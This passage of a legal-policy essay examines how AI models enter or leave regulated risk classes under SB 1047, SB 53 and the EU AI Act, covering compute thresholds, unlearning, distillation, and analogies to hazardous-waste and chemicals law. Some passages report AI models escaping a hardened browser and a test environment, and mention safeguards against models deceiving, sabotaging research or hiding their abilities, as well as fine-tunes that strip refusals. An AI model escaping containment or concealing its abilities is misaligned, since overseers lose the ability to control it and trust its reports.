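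Dangerous knowledge is much harder to train into a model that never learned it than into one that had it removed. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of related text, which was more than ten times better than the methods that developers apply after training. The filtering didn't noticeably harm unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information that appeared in their input, for example from a search tool.

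In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues applied unlearning to one model, the teacher, and then trained a fresh model, the student, on its outputs, a process called distillation. The student learned to do what the teacher did, but mostly didn't acquire the capabilities that unlearning had suppressed in the teacher. It resisted retraining to restore those capabilities about as well as a model that had never seen the material, and took 60% to 80% as much compute to produce.

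These experiments used models far smaller than today's frontier models, and the exact numbers may not carry over. They still rule out exempting a model from regulation just because it now scores badly on a test of the dangerous skill. A law with that rule would have exempted models whose skill Che and colleagues could restore in 16 steps.

A better exit test would compare the effort needed to restore the capability to the model with the effort needed to teach it to a similar model that never had it. If the two are about the same, an attacker gains no advantage from the model's history, and a regulator has little reason to keep relying on that history. If restoring the capability takes far less effort, the model effectively still has it for anyone who holds the weights. A perfect control for a frontier model would cost as much to build as the original, so a regulator would probably have to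 accept a smaller one.

Someone may also find an easier way to restore the capability a year later, which is a reason to make any exit conditional. The Commission already attaches such a condition to a related decision. When it accepts a developer's argument that a model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class, the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially, or if the information behind the decision proves substantially incomplete or wrong. The Commission can then reverse its decision. For an unlearned model, a published experiment that restores the capability in a similar model would be an obvious trigger for a new notification.

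### Copies, fine-tunes and students

SB 1047 initially defined derivative models broadly. In the April 2024 text, they included modified and unmodified copies of a model and combinations of a model with other software. The text excluded only "an entirely independently trained" model. Osier Mini was arguably a derivative under this definition because, although it isn't a copy, it learned from another model's answers and so was hardly independent of that model.

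The bill required the developer of the parent model, not the people who made derivatives, to make the safety determination. The developer had to withhold a model from release if there was an unreasonable risk that somebody could use it, "or a derivative model based on it", to cause critical harm. The developer also had to set reasonable requirements for anyone who built on the model. A past test normally follows a capability from parent to descendant, whereas this bill assigned responsibility for the descendant to the parent's developer.

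Holding a company responsible for what strangers do with its published weights is harsh, because the company has no idea what they will do. The final version of SB 1047 therefore limited that responsibility. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, on the blog thezvi, explains that the original developer answered for a fine-tuned version unless the fine-tuner had spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. A version that met both thresholds was a covered model in its own right, and the fine-tuner answered for it. The original developer also did not have to be able to shut down copies outside its control.

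The final bill also replaced the open-ended definition of a derivative with a list, which Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) set out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. Everything on the list is a copy of a covered model, whether unmodified, lightly fine-tuned, altered in some other way or combined with other software, so Osier Mini would no longer have been a derivative.

The EU's AI Act doesn't specify when somebody who modifies a model takes over the original developer's duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes the "provider", the Act's term for the responsible company, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate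 the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model in the systemic-risk class and a third of 10^23 for other models. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes cases in which a modifier becomes a provider as exceptional, and the Commission acknowledges in the guidelines that few modifications may currently qualify.

If the parent model is in the systemic-risk class and the modifier crosses the threshold, the Commission presumes that the new model also has high-impact capabilities. This is the closest the EU rules come to a test of past possession based on the parent model. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on all the duties for managing systemic risk. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will affect the risk, which implies that it should foresee the effects of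 smaller ones.

Compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. The guidelines estimate the training compute of many large language models as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By that formula, the longest retraining in *Deep Ignorance* took about 1.2 × 10^19 operations. The lower of the Commission's two fallback figures is about 2,700 times as large, so somebody who restored a dangerous capability on that scale would be far below the indicator. The Commission could still treat them as a provider, because the indicator isn't the rule itself and a significant change in systemic risk is enough, but the compute figure would give them little warning of this.

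Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a lower figure for a different purpose, which was to decide when fine-tuning should count toward the compute threshold that makes a model subject to regulation. They estimated that fine-tuning improves a language model's general performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it uses 14.4% of the original training compute, and they recommended that the US count it above 15%. Three families of fine-tuned models in their paper, including one that Google had trained on mathematics, used less than 10%. They note that fine-tuning can have a considerable effect on narrow tasks, and a hazardous capability may well be a narrow task.

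Distillation is the larger gap. Under the guidelines, a developer that builds on another model's weights counts the compute used to produce those weights. A developer that trains on another model's answers counts the compute used to generate the answers, unless they are publicly accessible, but not the compute used to train the other model. Suppose that training Osier Research took 2 × 10^26 operations, and that generating its answers and training Osier Mini on them took 6 × 10^24 altogether. A lightly fine-tuned copy of Osier Research would be far above the EU's threshold of 10^25, while Osier Mini would be below it, even if it had learned to do nearly everything Osier Research could.

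Before the guidelines came out, Pistillo and Villalobos had recommended allowing for a compute saving of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses a model in this way. If regulators applied the full factor of ten, they would treat Osier Mini as a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, well inside the class.

Osier's maker may not escape anyway, because the guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model. They also list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. On that reading, Osier Mini is part of Osier. The company could answer that Mini started as an untrained network and had its own training run. A rival that distilled Osier Research would have an even stronger argument, since the single-model rule applies only to work that the provider does or commissions.

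The table assumes that Osier Research itself is large enough for both sets of rules.

| | SB 1047, final version | Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Osier Public | Derivative; Osier's maker answers for it | Same model as Osier Research |
| An outsider's cheap fine-tune that removes the refusals | Derivative; Osier's maker still answers for it | Usually no new provider |
| An outsider's fine-tune above the compute and cost limits | New covered model; the fine-tuner answers for it | New provider; presumption of high-impact capabilities |
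| Osier Mini | Not a derivative, because it isn't a copy | Perhaps the same model as Osier Research; if not, the parent's training compute doesn't count |

Whether learning from a model's answers should count as descent depends on what the answers contain. The student in the unlearning experiment didn't inherit the capability hidden in its teacher, so a law that treated every student as dangerous would discourage one of the better ways to remove a capability. But Cloud, Le and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a student can acquire a teacher's preferences, such as a fondness for owls, from unrelated lists of numbers, though only when the two started from the same base model or closely matched ones. Preferences aren't capabilities, but the result suggests that a drafter should at least distinguish students that share their teacher's base model from those that don't. Osier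 Mini also learned from an unrestricted teacher, so if the questions included requests for attack code, it could easily have learned to write it.

### Models that the frontier has overtaken

The Commission's guidelines confirm that the standard for the systemic-risk class will change as models improve. How a model can leave the class once newer models have surpassed it depends on how it was placed in it.

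Some models enter the class because the Commission designates them by name. Under Article 52(5) of the AI Act, the provider of such a model can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation, and again six months after any decision to maintain it. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". Being overtaken by other companies' models seems the clearest example of such a reason, because it is new by nature and the provider can document it with those companies' test results. An argument that the Commission was wrong from the start would not qualify, however good, because the reason isn't new. Better safeguards probably wouldn't qualify either, since the Commission doesn't accept them as a reason to stay out of the class.

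Article 52(5) doesn't apply to models that enter because their training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. When providers notify the Commission of such a model, they can argue that it isn't among the most advanced, and the Commission compares it with other models at that time. If it was among the most advanced then, the guidelines describe no procedure for showing later that it has fallen behind. The presumption also doesn't lapse by itself, because the model's training compute can't fall.

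The Commission could remedy this by raising the threshold, as the Act allows. Pistillo and Villalobos put the number of models above it at around 20 at the end of 2024. By April 2026, tens of models were expected to pass it within months, and experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, which dates from 2023. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to doing so. The July 2026 amendments to the Act changed Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles in between, which contain the definition of the class, the threshold and the reassessment procedure.

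A model that has been overtaken by newer ones is less novel than before but no less dangerous, so it isn't obvious that it should drop out of the law's category of dangerous models. A law meant both to discover new abilities and to guard against known ones needs a separate rule for each purpose on when a model stops being covered. The EU's definition, which compares a model with the most advanced ones, serves only the first purpose.

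### Hazardous waste and the derived-from rule

American regulators have argued for more than 40 years about when hazardous waste legally stops being hazardous. Under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976, waste can be hazardous because the Environmental Protection Agency has listed it, as it has certain used solvents and industrial sludges. Waste can also be hazardous because of a measurable property: it catches fire easily, is corrosive, reacts violently or leaches poisons above set limits.

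The EPA's 1980 derived-from rule covers the residue left after hazardous waste is treated, stored or disposed of, such as ash, sludge or the liquid that seeps out of a landfill. If the original waste was hazardous only because of a measurable property, the residue is no longer regulated once it has no such property. If the original was on a list, the residue stays hazardous however clean it is, until the EPA grants a petition to delist it. The petitioner, usually one plant asking about one kind of waste, has to show that the residue no longer meets the criteria that led the EPA to list the original. The EPA must also consider whether anything else in the residue could make it hazardous.

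A companion rule did much the same for listed waste mixed with ordinary waste. Both rules were meant to stop companies from diluting a listed waste or partly burning it, then claiming that the result was a new, unlisted substance. Osier's maker could make a similar claim about Osier Mini.

Shell Oil and other companies challenged the rules, and in *Shell Oil Co. v. EPA* (1991) the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck both down because the EPA's original proposal hadn't given the public fair warning of either rule, and so no proper chance to comment. The court didn't decide whether the rules were too broad. It recognized that a sudden gap in hazardous waste regulation could be dangerous, and suggested that the EPA might bring the rules back temporarily without the usual notice. The EPA did so early in 1992.

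The case did not resolve the complaint that the rules were too broad. An incinerator can destroy nearly all of the harmful chemicals in a listed waste, but the ash is still legally hazardous waste and needs the same expensive disposal. The EPA accepted that the rules over-regulated some low-risk waste. In the 1990s it proposed concentrations below which residues would automatically be exempt, but it never adopted them as a general exemption. The final version, issued in 2001, kept both rules but exempted some wastes listed only because they were ignitable, corrosive or reactive. The same appeals court upheld that version in 2003.

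The distinction between listed waste and waste with a measurable property is useful for AI. An automatic exit is safe when the measurement is reliable, as when a laboratory confirms that a sample of ash doesn't leach lead. Nobody can yet confirm as reliably that a model has lost a capability. That favors treating a model with a proven hazardous capability like listed waste, so that it stays in the class until its developer wins a petition. The 2001 exit suggests that the regulator could keep this burden reasonable by recording exactly which capability put the model in the class, so the developer knows what it has to disprove.

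The analogy with waste fails because a model can have far more derivatives. Burning a barrel of sludge produces a limited amount of ash, and the plant's operator knows where the sludge came from. A model with public weights can have thousands of fine-tuned versions, most of them made for ordinary uses such as writing recipes or customer service. A derived-from rule for AI would cover all of them unless it set a minimum threshold, and no agency could process that many petitions for exemption. The agency could exempt whole categories, such as models fine-tuned on data unrelated to the hazard, or it could follow SB 1047 and leave the burden with the original model's developer.

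### When a record lightens the burden

A model's history can also count in its favor, as a chemical's can under the US Toxic Substances Control Act. A company that wants to make a substance that isn't on the Act's list of existing substances must notify the EPA at least 90 days in advance, and since 2016 the agency has had to reach a finding about the risk before production can start. Once production begins, the substance goes on the list, and other companies can generally make it without repeating the process.

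When the EPA first compiled the list in the late 1970s, it included roughly 60,000 substances because companies were already making them. Most had never had a safety review, which is a well-known flaw of the list. Asbestos was on the list. In 1989 the EPA tried to ban nearly all products containing it, but in 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban because the agency hadn't justified it well enough. A similar list of existing AI models would give the same advantage to whatever was on the market when the law passed. Chemicals law partly remedies this by letting the EPA declare a particular use of a listed substance to be a significant new use, which companies must report to the agency before they start. Connecting an AI model to hacking tools might be treated as such a use.

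SB 1047's April text was meant to base the advantage on safety instead of familiarity. Before training a model, a developer could conclude that it was safe by comparing it with a reference model. The new model would have to score lower than the reference on all the relevant general benchmarks and have no greater general capability. The reference could be a model that was too small for the bill to cover and that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or another model whose developer had already made a safety determination. The developer then had to certify its reasoning under penalty of perjury.

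This would have spared many developers an expensive round of testing for models that added nothing new. It also prevents small increases from adding up to something dangerous when each model serves as the reference for the next, because every model has to score below its reference.

The bill could still have missed a dangerous model because the benchmarks measured general performance. A model trained mostly on virology could score below the reference model on every general benchmark and still have far more dangerous knowledge. The bill would have been safer if it had also required the new model to have no specialized training in a hazardous field, or to score below the reference model on tests of the specific hazard.

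If a developer wrongly found a model safe, the error would also have spread to everyone who used that model as a reference. The bill protected a developer that made a good-faith error, as long as it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the bill's other requirements. But the bill had no provision for telling developers who had used the model as a reference. A public register of reference models would fix this fairly easily, because when the regulator withdrew one, it could see which other models needed reassessing.

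## Perceived possession by rule: reasonable belief, failure to exclude, and presumption

SB 1047's rule on reference models let a developer treat a new model as safe before anyone had tested it, but most rules that apply before testing treat a model as dangerous without proof that it is. A legislature can base such a rule on what a developer could reasonably expect of the model, on the developer's failure to rule out a dangerous capability, or on a measurable fact, usually training compute, from which the law presumes the capability. None of these rules requires an official to single out a model.

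### What a developer could reasonably expect

The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered a model trained with fewer operations if it used enough that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" as a model above that threshold in 2024. Performance meant scores on common benchmarks of general ability. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the clause was meant to "future-proof" the bill against better training methods.

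Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A developer could then match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations using 2.5 × 10^25 operations in 2026 and about 6 × 10^24 in 2028. A fixed threshold of 10^26 would miss both later models, but the expectation clause would cover them.

The word "reasonably" made the test objective. A developer couldn't avoid the bill's duties by saying it had expected little if a competent developer would have expected more. That mattered because the duties began before training, when the developer had forecasts but no scores.

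But the clause gave developers little to compare those forecasts with. In the spring of 2024 the compute threshold was above the estimated training compute of GPT-4 and of Google's Gemini models, so a developer would have had to compare a forecast for its own model with a guess about someone else's. Two models trained with the same compute can also differ a lot in quality, and the clause didn't specify whether a smaller model had to match the best of them or the worst. It also didn't specify whether to judge a model before or after training. If a model far exceeded every forecast, nobody could reasonably have expected its performance before training, but everybody would know about it afterwards, so a court could have read the clause as either covering the model or excluding it.

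Osier Mini, the invented model trained on Osier Research's answers, shows another gap in the clause. Anyone who knew how the company had trained Mini would expect it to do well. But the clause required that expectation to follow from the amount of compute, and the company could argue that Mini's skill came from its teacher model. A drafter could close this gap by basing the expectation on everything the developer knows about the model, including its training data and its teacher model.

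The clause also fixed the comparison at the 2024 level of performance. As that level became cheaper to reach, the clause would have covered more developers every year, including some nowhere near the frontier. The June amendments replaced it with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. *Legal Considerations* points out that this reversed the effect. The expectation clause was an alternative to the compute threshold and so brought in more models, while the cost requirement excluded some models that met the threshold. The final bill would not have covered a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations if falling computing prices had brought its training cost down to $90 million. A state agency could have reset the compute figure from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the cost figure.

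### What a developer could not rule out

Under SB 1047, the developer of a covered model could avoid most of the bill's duties by ruling out a hazardous capability. Early drafts called this a "positive safety determination" and required developers to consider before training whether they could make one. By May 2024 the bill called it a "limited duty exemption", and seeking one was optional.

The developer had to exclude the possibility that the model had a dangerous capability or "may come close to possessing" one, after allowing for a reasonable margin for safety and for later modifications. For example, a model that completes most of the steps of breaking into a practice network, but fails to get in, lacks the capability but comes close. A model that stops much earlier might still get further with better testers, which the margin was meant to account for, or after an outsider has fine-tuned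 it. If the developer couldn't exclude all of these possibilities, it had the full set of duties, even though nobody had found anything dangerous.

Before training, a developer could qualify only through the comparison with a reference model. After training, it could qualify through tests, but its safety protocol had to name the tests and the results that would be good enough, with enough detail for outsiders to repeat the procedure. A developer that followed these rules couldn't choose the pass mark after seeing the score. The tests also had to address the possibility that somebody would use the model to create another model with hazardous capabilities.

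A developer that couldn't qualify could still train and release its model, unless an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Besides the security, shutdown and testing duties, the text published by the California Legislature required an annual certificate of compliance, signed under penalty of perjury by the chief technology officer or someone more senior.

Some critics misread the bill as saying that developers needed the exemption to train any AI model. The bill imposed no duties on developers of models outside its definition, and the developer of a covered model could adopt the safeguards instead of claiming the exemption. Other critics feared that an engineer could go to prison for a mistake on a form. Supporters replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie, and that the bill excused good-faith errors if the developer reported them in time.

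The objection about proving a negative was stronger, because no set of tests can show that nobody will ever get a dangerous capability out of a model. Supporters answered that "reasonably" excluded far-fetched possibilities, and that a developer with real doubts about its model ought to have safeguards. That answer works well for a company that keeps control of its model, but much less well for one that publishes the weights, because anybody can remove the safeguards and the company can't take the weights back. If such a company failed the exclusion test, it might not have been able to publish the weights at all. Some supporters accepted that result.

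In June 2024 the legislature softened the wording to require a developer to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to one, adding that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The old wording had contained two layers of possibility, since the developer had to exclude the possibility that a model *may* come close. The new wording was also more familiar, because auditors use "reasonable assurance" for a high but not absolute level of confidence in a company's accounts.

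The developer still bore the burden, however, and still had to allow for a safety margin and for modifications. The bill also gave no figure for how much doubt was acceptable. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, about 1% of those that passed the test were still dangerous. That might be reasonable assurance if the danger is help with a $500 million cyberattack, but not if it is help with a mass-casualty weapon.

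The version that the legislature passed in August dropped the exemption and instead required developers to take "reasonable care" against unreasonable risks. Developers no longer had to prove that a model lacked dangerous capabilities, but a developer whose covered model was plainly harmless could no longer be exempted from the duties.

### Companies that apply the exclusion test to themselves

The exclusion test never became law in California, but AI companies have adopted versions of it in their own safety policies. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3. These include filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the weights. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger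 protections if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company hadn't determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" one.

That rule closely resembles SB 1047's. Anthropic also said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. The company still had to rule out a need for the next level of protection, and it did so for the same model, even though it could not rule out a need for the current level.

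OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. The company first applied the framework's High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and those for cybersecurity to a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports no definitive evidence that the model reaches this level. OpenAI applied the safeguards because it could not "rule out the possibility" that the model does.

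OpenAI designed its tests so that they can rule the capability out but can't establish it. The company studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required skill at finding flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It therefore tests models on professional hacking puzzles, simulated networks and real flaws in web applications. A model that falls short on any of these is probably not High, but one that passes them all might not be either, because the simulated networks have no defenders and the puzzles follow scripted paths.

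GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI had judged its predecessor not consistent enough, yet GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on the benchmark that measures consistency and its predecessor scored 87%. If a law attached duties to such a result, developers would have good reason to dispute a few points. OpenAI usefully guards against low scores by counting a refusal as a success when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

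The company's next major precautionary decision shows how much earlier a developer can act under an exclusion test. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of testing an unreleased model called Astra, the company could not rule out that it had reached the Critical level, the one above High. A model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model for risky actions during training and testing.

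By September 1, OpenAI had confirmed the suspicion. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent ones. While working on that test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also escaped from a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI (2026) released GPT-6 Astra later that month as its first model at the Critical level.

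A rule that required proof would have applied 25 days later than OpenAI's did. Astra was already running inside the company during those 25 days, and other OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment the month before.

Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that OpenAI complained of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security measures. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, argued that if California required such measures of everyone, the cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. A law that triggers expensive duties on suspicion therefore needs to consider which companies could afford them if the suspicion were wrong.

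### When nobody needs to find out

A company that has already applied the stricter safeguards has less reason to find out whether the model needed them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, assesses the model against a threshold called CB-1. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, known chemical or biological weapons. The summary says "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities", but a later passage says the question is difficult to answer with full confidence and describes earlier models as "conservatively treated" as having these capabilities. Another passage concludes that the model "may cross" the threshold.

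Under Anthropic's policy, these phrases all lead to the same safeguards. In a statute, they could lead to different results, because the first comes close to admitting present possession, while the others support only a finding of perceived possession. According to the card, Anthropic may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold when the matching safeguards are already in place. This is a sensible use of a company's time, but a model could stay in a regulated class for years because nobody tried to resolve the doubt. To get an answer, a legislature would have to require further tests by a deadline.

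For the next threshold, CB-2, Anthropic did rule the capability out, though the evidence was mixed. A model crosses CB-2 if it can stand in for the experts whose scarcity is the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. No expert who tested the model rated it as equal to a world-leading specialist, and testers found that it seldom had new ideas and often made mistakes that only an expert would catch. But in a defensive exercise, teams of biologists used the model to plan how to protect a crop against an engineered disease, and graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists'. Despite ruling out CB-2, Anthropic restricted access to some biology research capabilities. Another developer with the same results could have decided that it couldn't rule CB-2 out.

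Exclusion has also become harder for AI research capabilities. In a February 2026 entry on its policy page, Anthropic (2023) wrote that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. It had therefore committed to writing a report on sabotage risk for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Judging which of two models is more capable is easier than judging whether a model is dangerous. SB 1047 had used a similar comparison, but to excuse developers from duties.

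### How a company's threshold becomes a legal duty

Since January 2026, breaking such a commitment can be illegal in California. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, including their own capability thresholds, and comply with it. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

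The assessment that SB 53 requires is a present test, but a developer may write a perceived test into its framework and must then comply with it. A company that promises safeguards whenever it can't rule out a capability therefore takes on a heavier legal duty than a rival that promises them only once the capability is proven, which gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

A company can also change its promises without anyone's approval, though it must publish a materially modified framework and its reasons within 30 days. The law applies only to the document that serves as the company's framework. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for this purpose, which it says sets out tiers for evaluating capabilities. The CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds appear in both that framework and its Responsible Scaling Policy. A commitment that appeared only in the policy would be harder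 to enforce under SB 53.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over these duties began within days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The group read the framework as requiring special safeguards for any model with High cyber capability, to prevent it from deceiving people, sabotaging research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High but didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place.

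OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. In its view, the safeguards are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had found no such autonomy in the model. OpenAI conceded in the system card that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that the safeguards applied regardless of autonomy, and it promised to clarify the intended meaning.

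OpenAI applied a different standard to each half of this condition. It treated the model as having the cyber capability because it couldn't rule that out, but for autonomy it relied on having no evidence of the capability. OpenAI also acknowledges in the system card that it lacked robust tests of long-range autonomy and used substitutes. The Midas Project similarly argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy when a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. If the framework had required OpenAI to rule autonomy out, it would have struggled to do so.

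Whether OpenAI broke the law depends first on what the framework required. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and thought the wording "doesn't look ambiguous". OpenAI's admission that readers could get the other impression also helps the complainants. When a contract is ambiguous, courts often read it against the party that wrote it, and a court might treat a framework the same way. It might instead give the company the benefit of the doubt, as courts do for defendants when a criminal statute is ambiguous. But SB 53's penalties are civil, and the act directs courts to construe it liberally.

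SB 53 excuses false or misleading statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to comply with a framework. An honest misreading could therefore excuse OpenAI's statements about compliance, but not a failure to comply. It could still reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

OpenAI also could not easily have argued that its existing precautions were enough. According to the system card, its system for monitoring internal use of the model reviewed activity only after it happened. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal deployment risks.

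Nolan reports that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law mostly requires companies to choose a plan and be honest about it. The dispute suggests that this is less simple than it sounds, because a framework that triggers safeguards on two conditions has to give a standard of proof for both.

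### The EU's presumption from compute

The EU uses a compute threshold instead of a company's judgment. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The presumption applies even if nobody suspects that the particular model has these capabilities, but the developer can try to rebut it.

The Commission's formula for estimating training compute gives 1.2 × 10^25 operations for a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens. The model would cross the threshold about five-sixths of the way through training. Its developer can't wait until then to notify the Commission, because Article 52 requires notice within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of the developer knowing that it will. According to the Act's preamble, training takes so much planning that developers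 can know this before they finish.

A developer that wants to rebut the presumption submits its arguments with the notification. It must show that, because of the model's specific characteristics, the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and it can't rely on safeguards to show this. The example model might have poor data and score well below the leading models. If training isn't over, the developer may have only forecasts to offer.

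The Commission then rejects the arguments if they aren't sufficiently substantiated, and the model remains in the systemic-risk class. If it accepts them, the model leaves the class for as long as the facts behind the decision hold. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision and doesn't suspend the developer's duties in the meantime, so uncertainty counts against the developer. In an ordinary lawsuit, by contrast, the party that alleges a fact usually has to prove it.

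A presumption like this is fair if most models above the threshold have the capability. That was plausible when few models had crossed it, but the standard for high-impact capabilities rises while the threshold stays fixed. Training a model with slightly more than 10^25 operations becomes weaker evidence of such capabilities every year but has the same legal effect. More developers will have good grounds for rebuttal, and the Commission will have to spend more time on models that nobody is worried about.

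According to *Legal Considerations*, crossing the threshold is sufficient but not necessary for a model to fall into the EU's class. A model below the threshold still belongs there if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it.

### California's line without a rebuttal

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer can't avoid this classification by showing that its model is useless to criminals. The definition also leaves out models below the threshold, however dangerous they may be. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

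The advantage is that a company can be certain of its status from its own training plans, because it becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much compute. The definition also counts only the compute that the company itself has used or intends to use, so someone who lightly fine-tunes another company's published model doesn't become a frontier developer, even though the model's total compute is above the threshold.

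An irrebuttable rule is easier to defend when its consequences are light. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue mainly has to report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses. These duties would hardly justify a hearing. If California required such a company to delay a release or buy expensive security, the case for letting it rebut the rule would be much stronger.

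| | Compute line | Can a model above the line get out? | Can a model below the line be covered? | Who can change the compute figure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, May 2024 | 10^26 | Yes, from most duties, through the exemption | Yes, if its expected performance is high enough | The legislature |
| SB 1047, final version | 10^26, and a cost above $100 million | No | Only as a large, expensive fine-tune of a covered model | A state agency, from 2027 |
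| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Yes, by rebuttal | Yes | The Commission |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | No | No | The legislature |

### Loopholes and obsolete numbers

When legal duties depend on a compute threshold, developers have a reason to stay below it. *Legal Considerations* connects this to Goodhart's Law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A company could plan a run of 9.9 × 10^25 operations and avoid SB 53 altogether.

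It could also get more ability from compute that the law doesn't count. SB 53 doesn't mention the compute that went into a teacher model. Osier Mini, at 6 × 10^24 operations, would be far below California's threshold and would still be below it if AB 1 lowered it to 10^25. The law also doesn't count the compute that a model uses when it answers, although Kelly and colleagues found that more reasoning can greatly improve the results.

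The number can also become outdated, as it did in the US export controls on supercomputers, which rated machines in millions of operations per second. From 1996, exporters could sell machines rated up to 7,000 to civilian buyers, and up to 2,000 to military buyers, in countries such as China and Russia without a license. Congress worried that this was too loose, so in 1997 it required exporters to notify the government before shipping anything above 2,000 to those countries. It also made the president wait 180 days after reporting to Congress before raising that figure.

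Two years later, Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, exceeded the lower limit. Apple made a television advertisement that showed it surrounded by tanks. By January 2001 the Clinton administration had raised the limit to 85,000, about twelve times the civilian figure of five years earlier. Even an up-to-date threshold would have had limited effect, because buyers could connect many ordinary machines to match the performance of one they weren't allowed to buy. The government replaced the measure in 2006.

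The 180-day wait made a bad measure worse because computers improved faster than the government could revise the rule. SB 53 has a similar weakness. The Department of Technology must make its first yearly recommendation on the definition by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can change the 10^26 figure, by passing another bill.

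## Perceived possession by decision: officials who designate a model

A compute threshold that only a legislature can change will eventually miss a dangerous model. Designation is one way to cover such a model. An official names it, and the law then treats it as part of the regulated class. Designation is much quicker than amending a statute, and the official can consider everything known about the model. But it also lets one office act against a single company, sometimes on evidence that nobody else has seen.

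The European Union has a detailed procedure for designating models but has not announced any use of it. The United States had hardly any procedure in June 2026, when a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to take its two newest models offline for 18 days.

### How the EU designates a model

Under Article 51(1)(b) of the *EU AI Act*, the Commission can classify a general-purpose model as having systemic risk by finding that it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those of a model with high-impact capabilities. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Designation requires no minimum amount of compute, so it could cover Osier Mini, which the compute-based presumption might miss.

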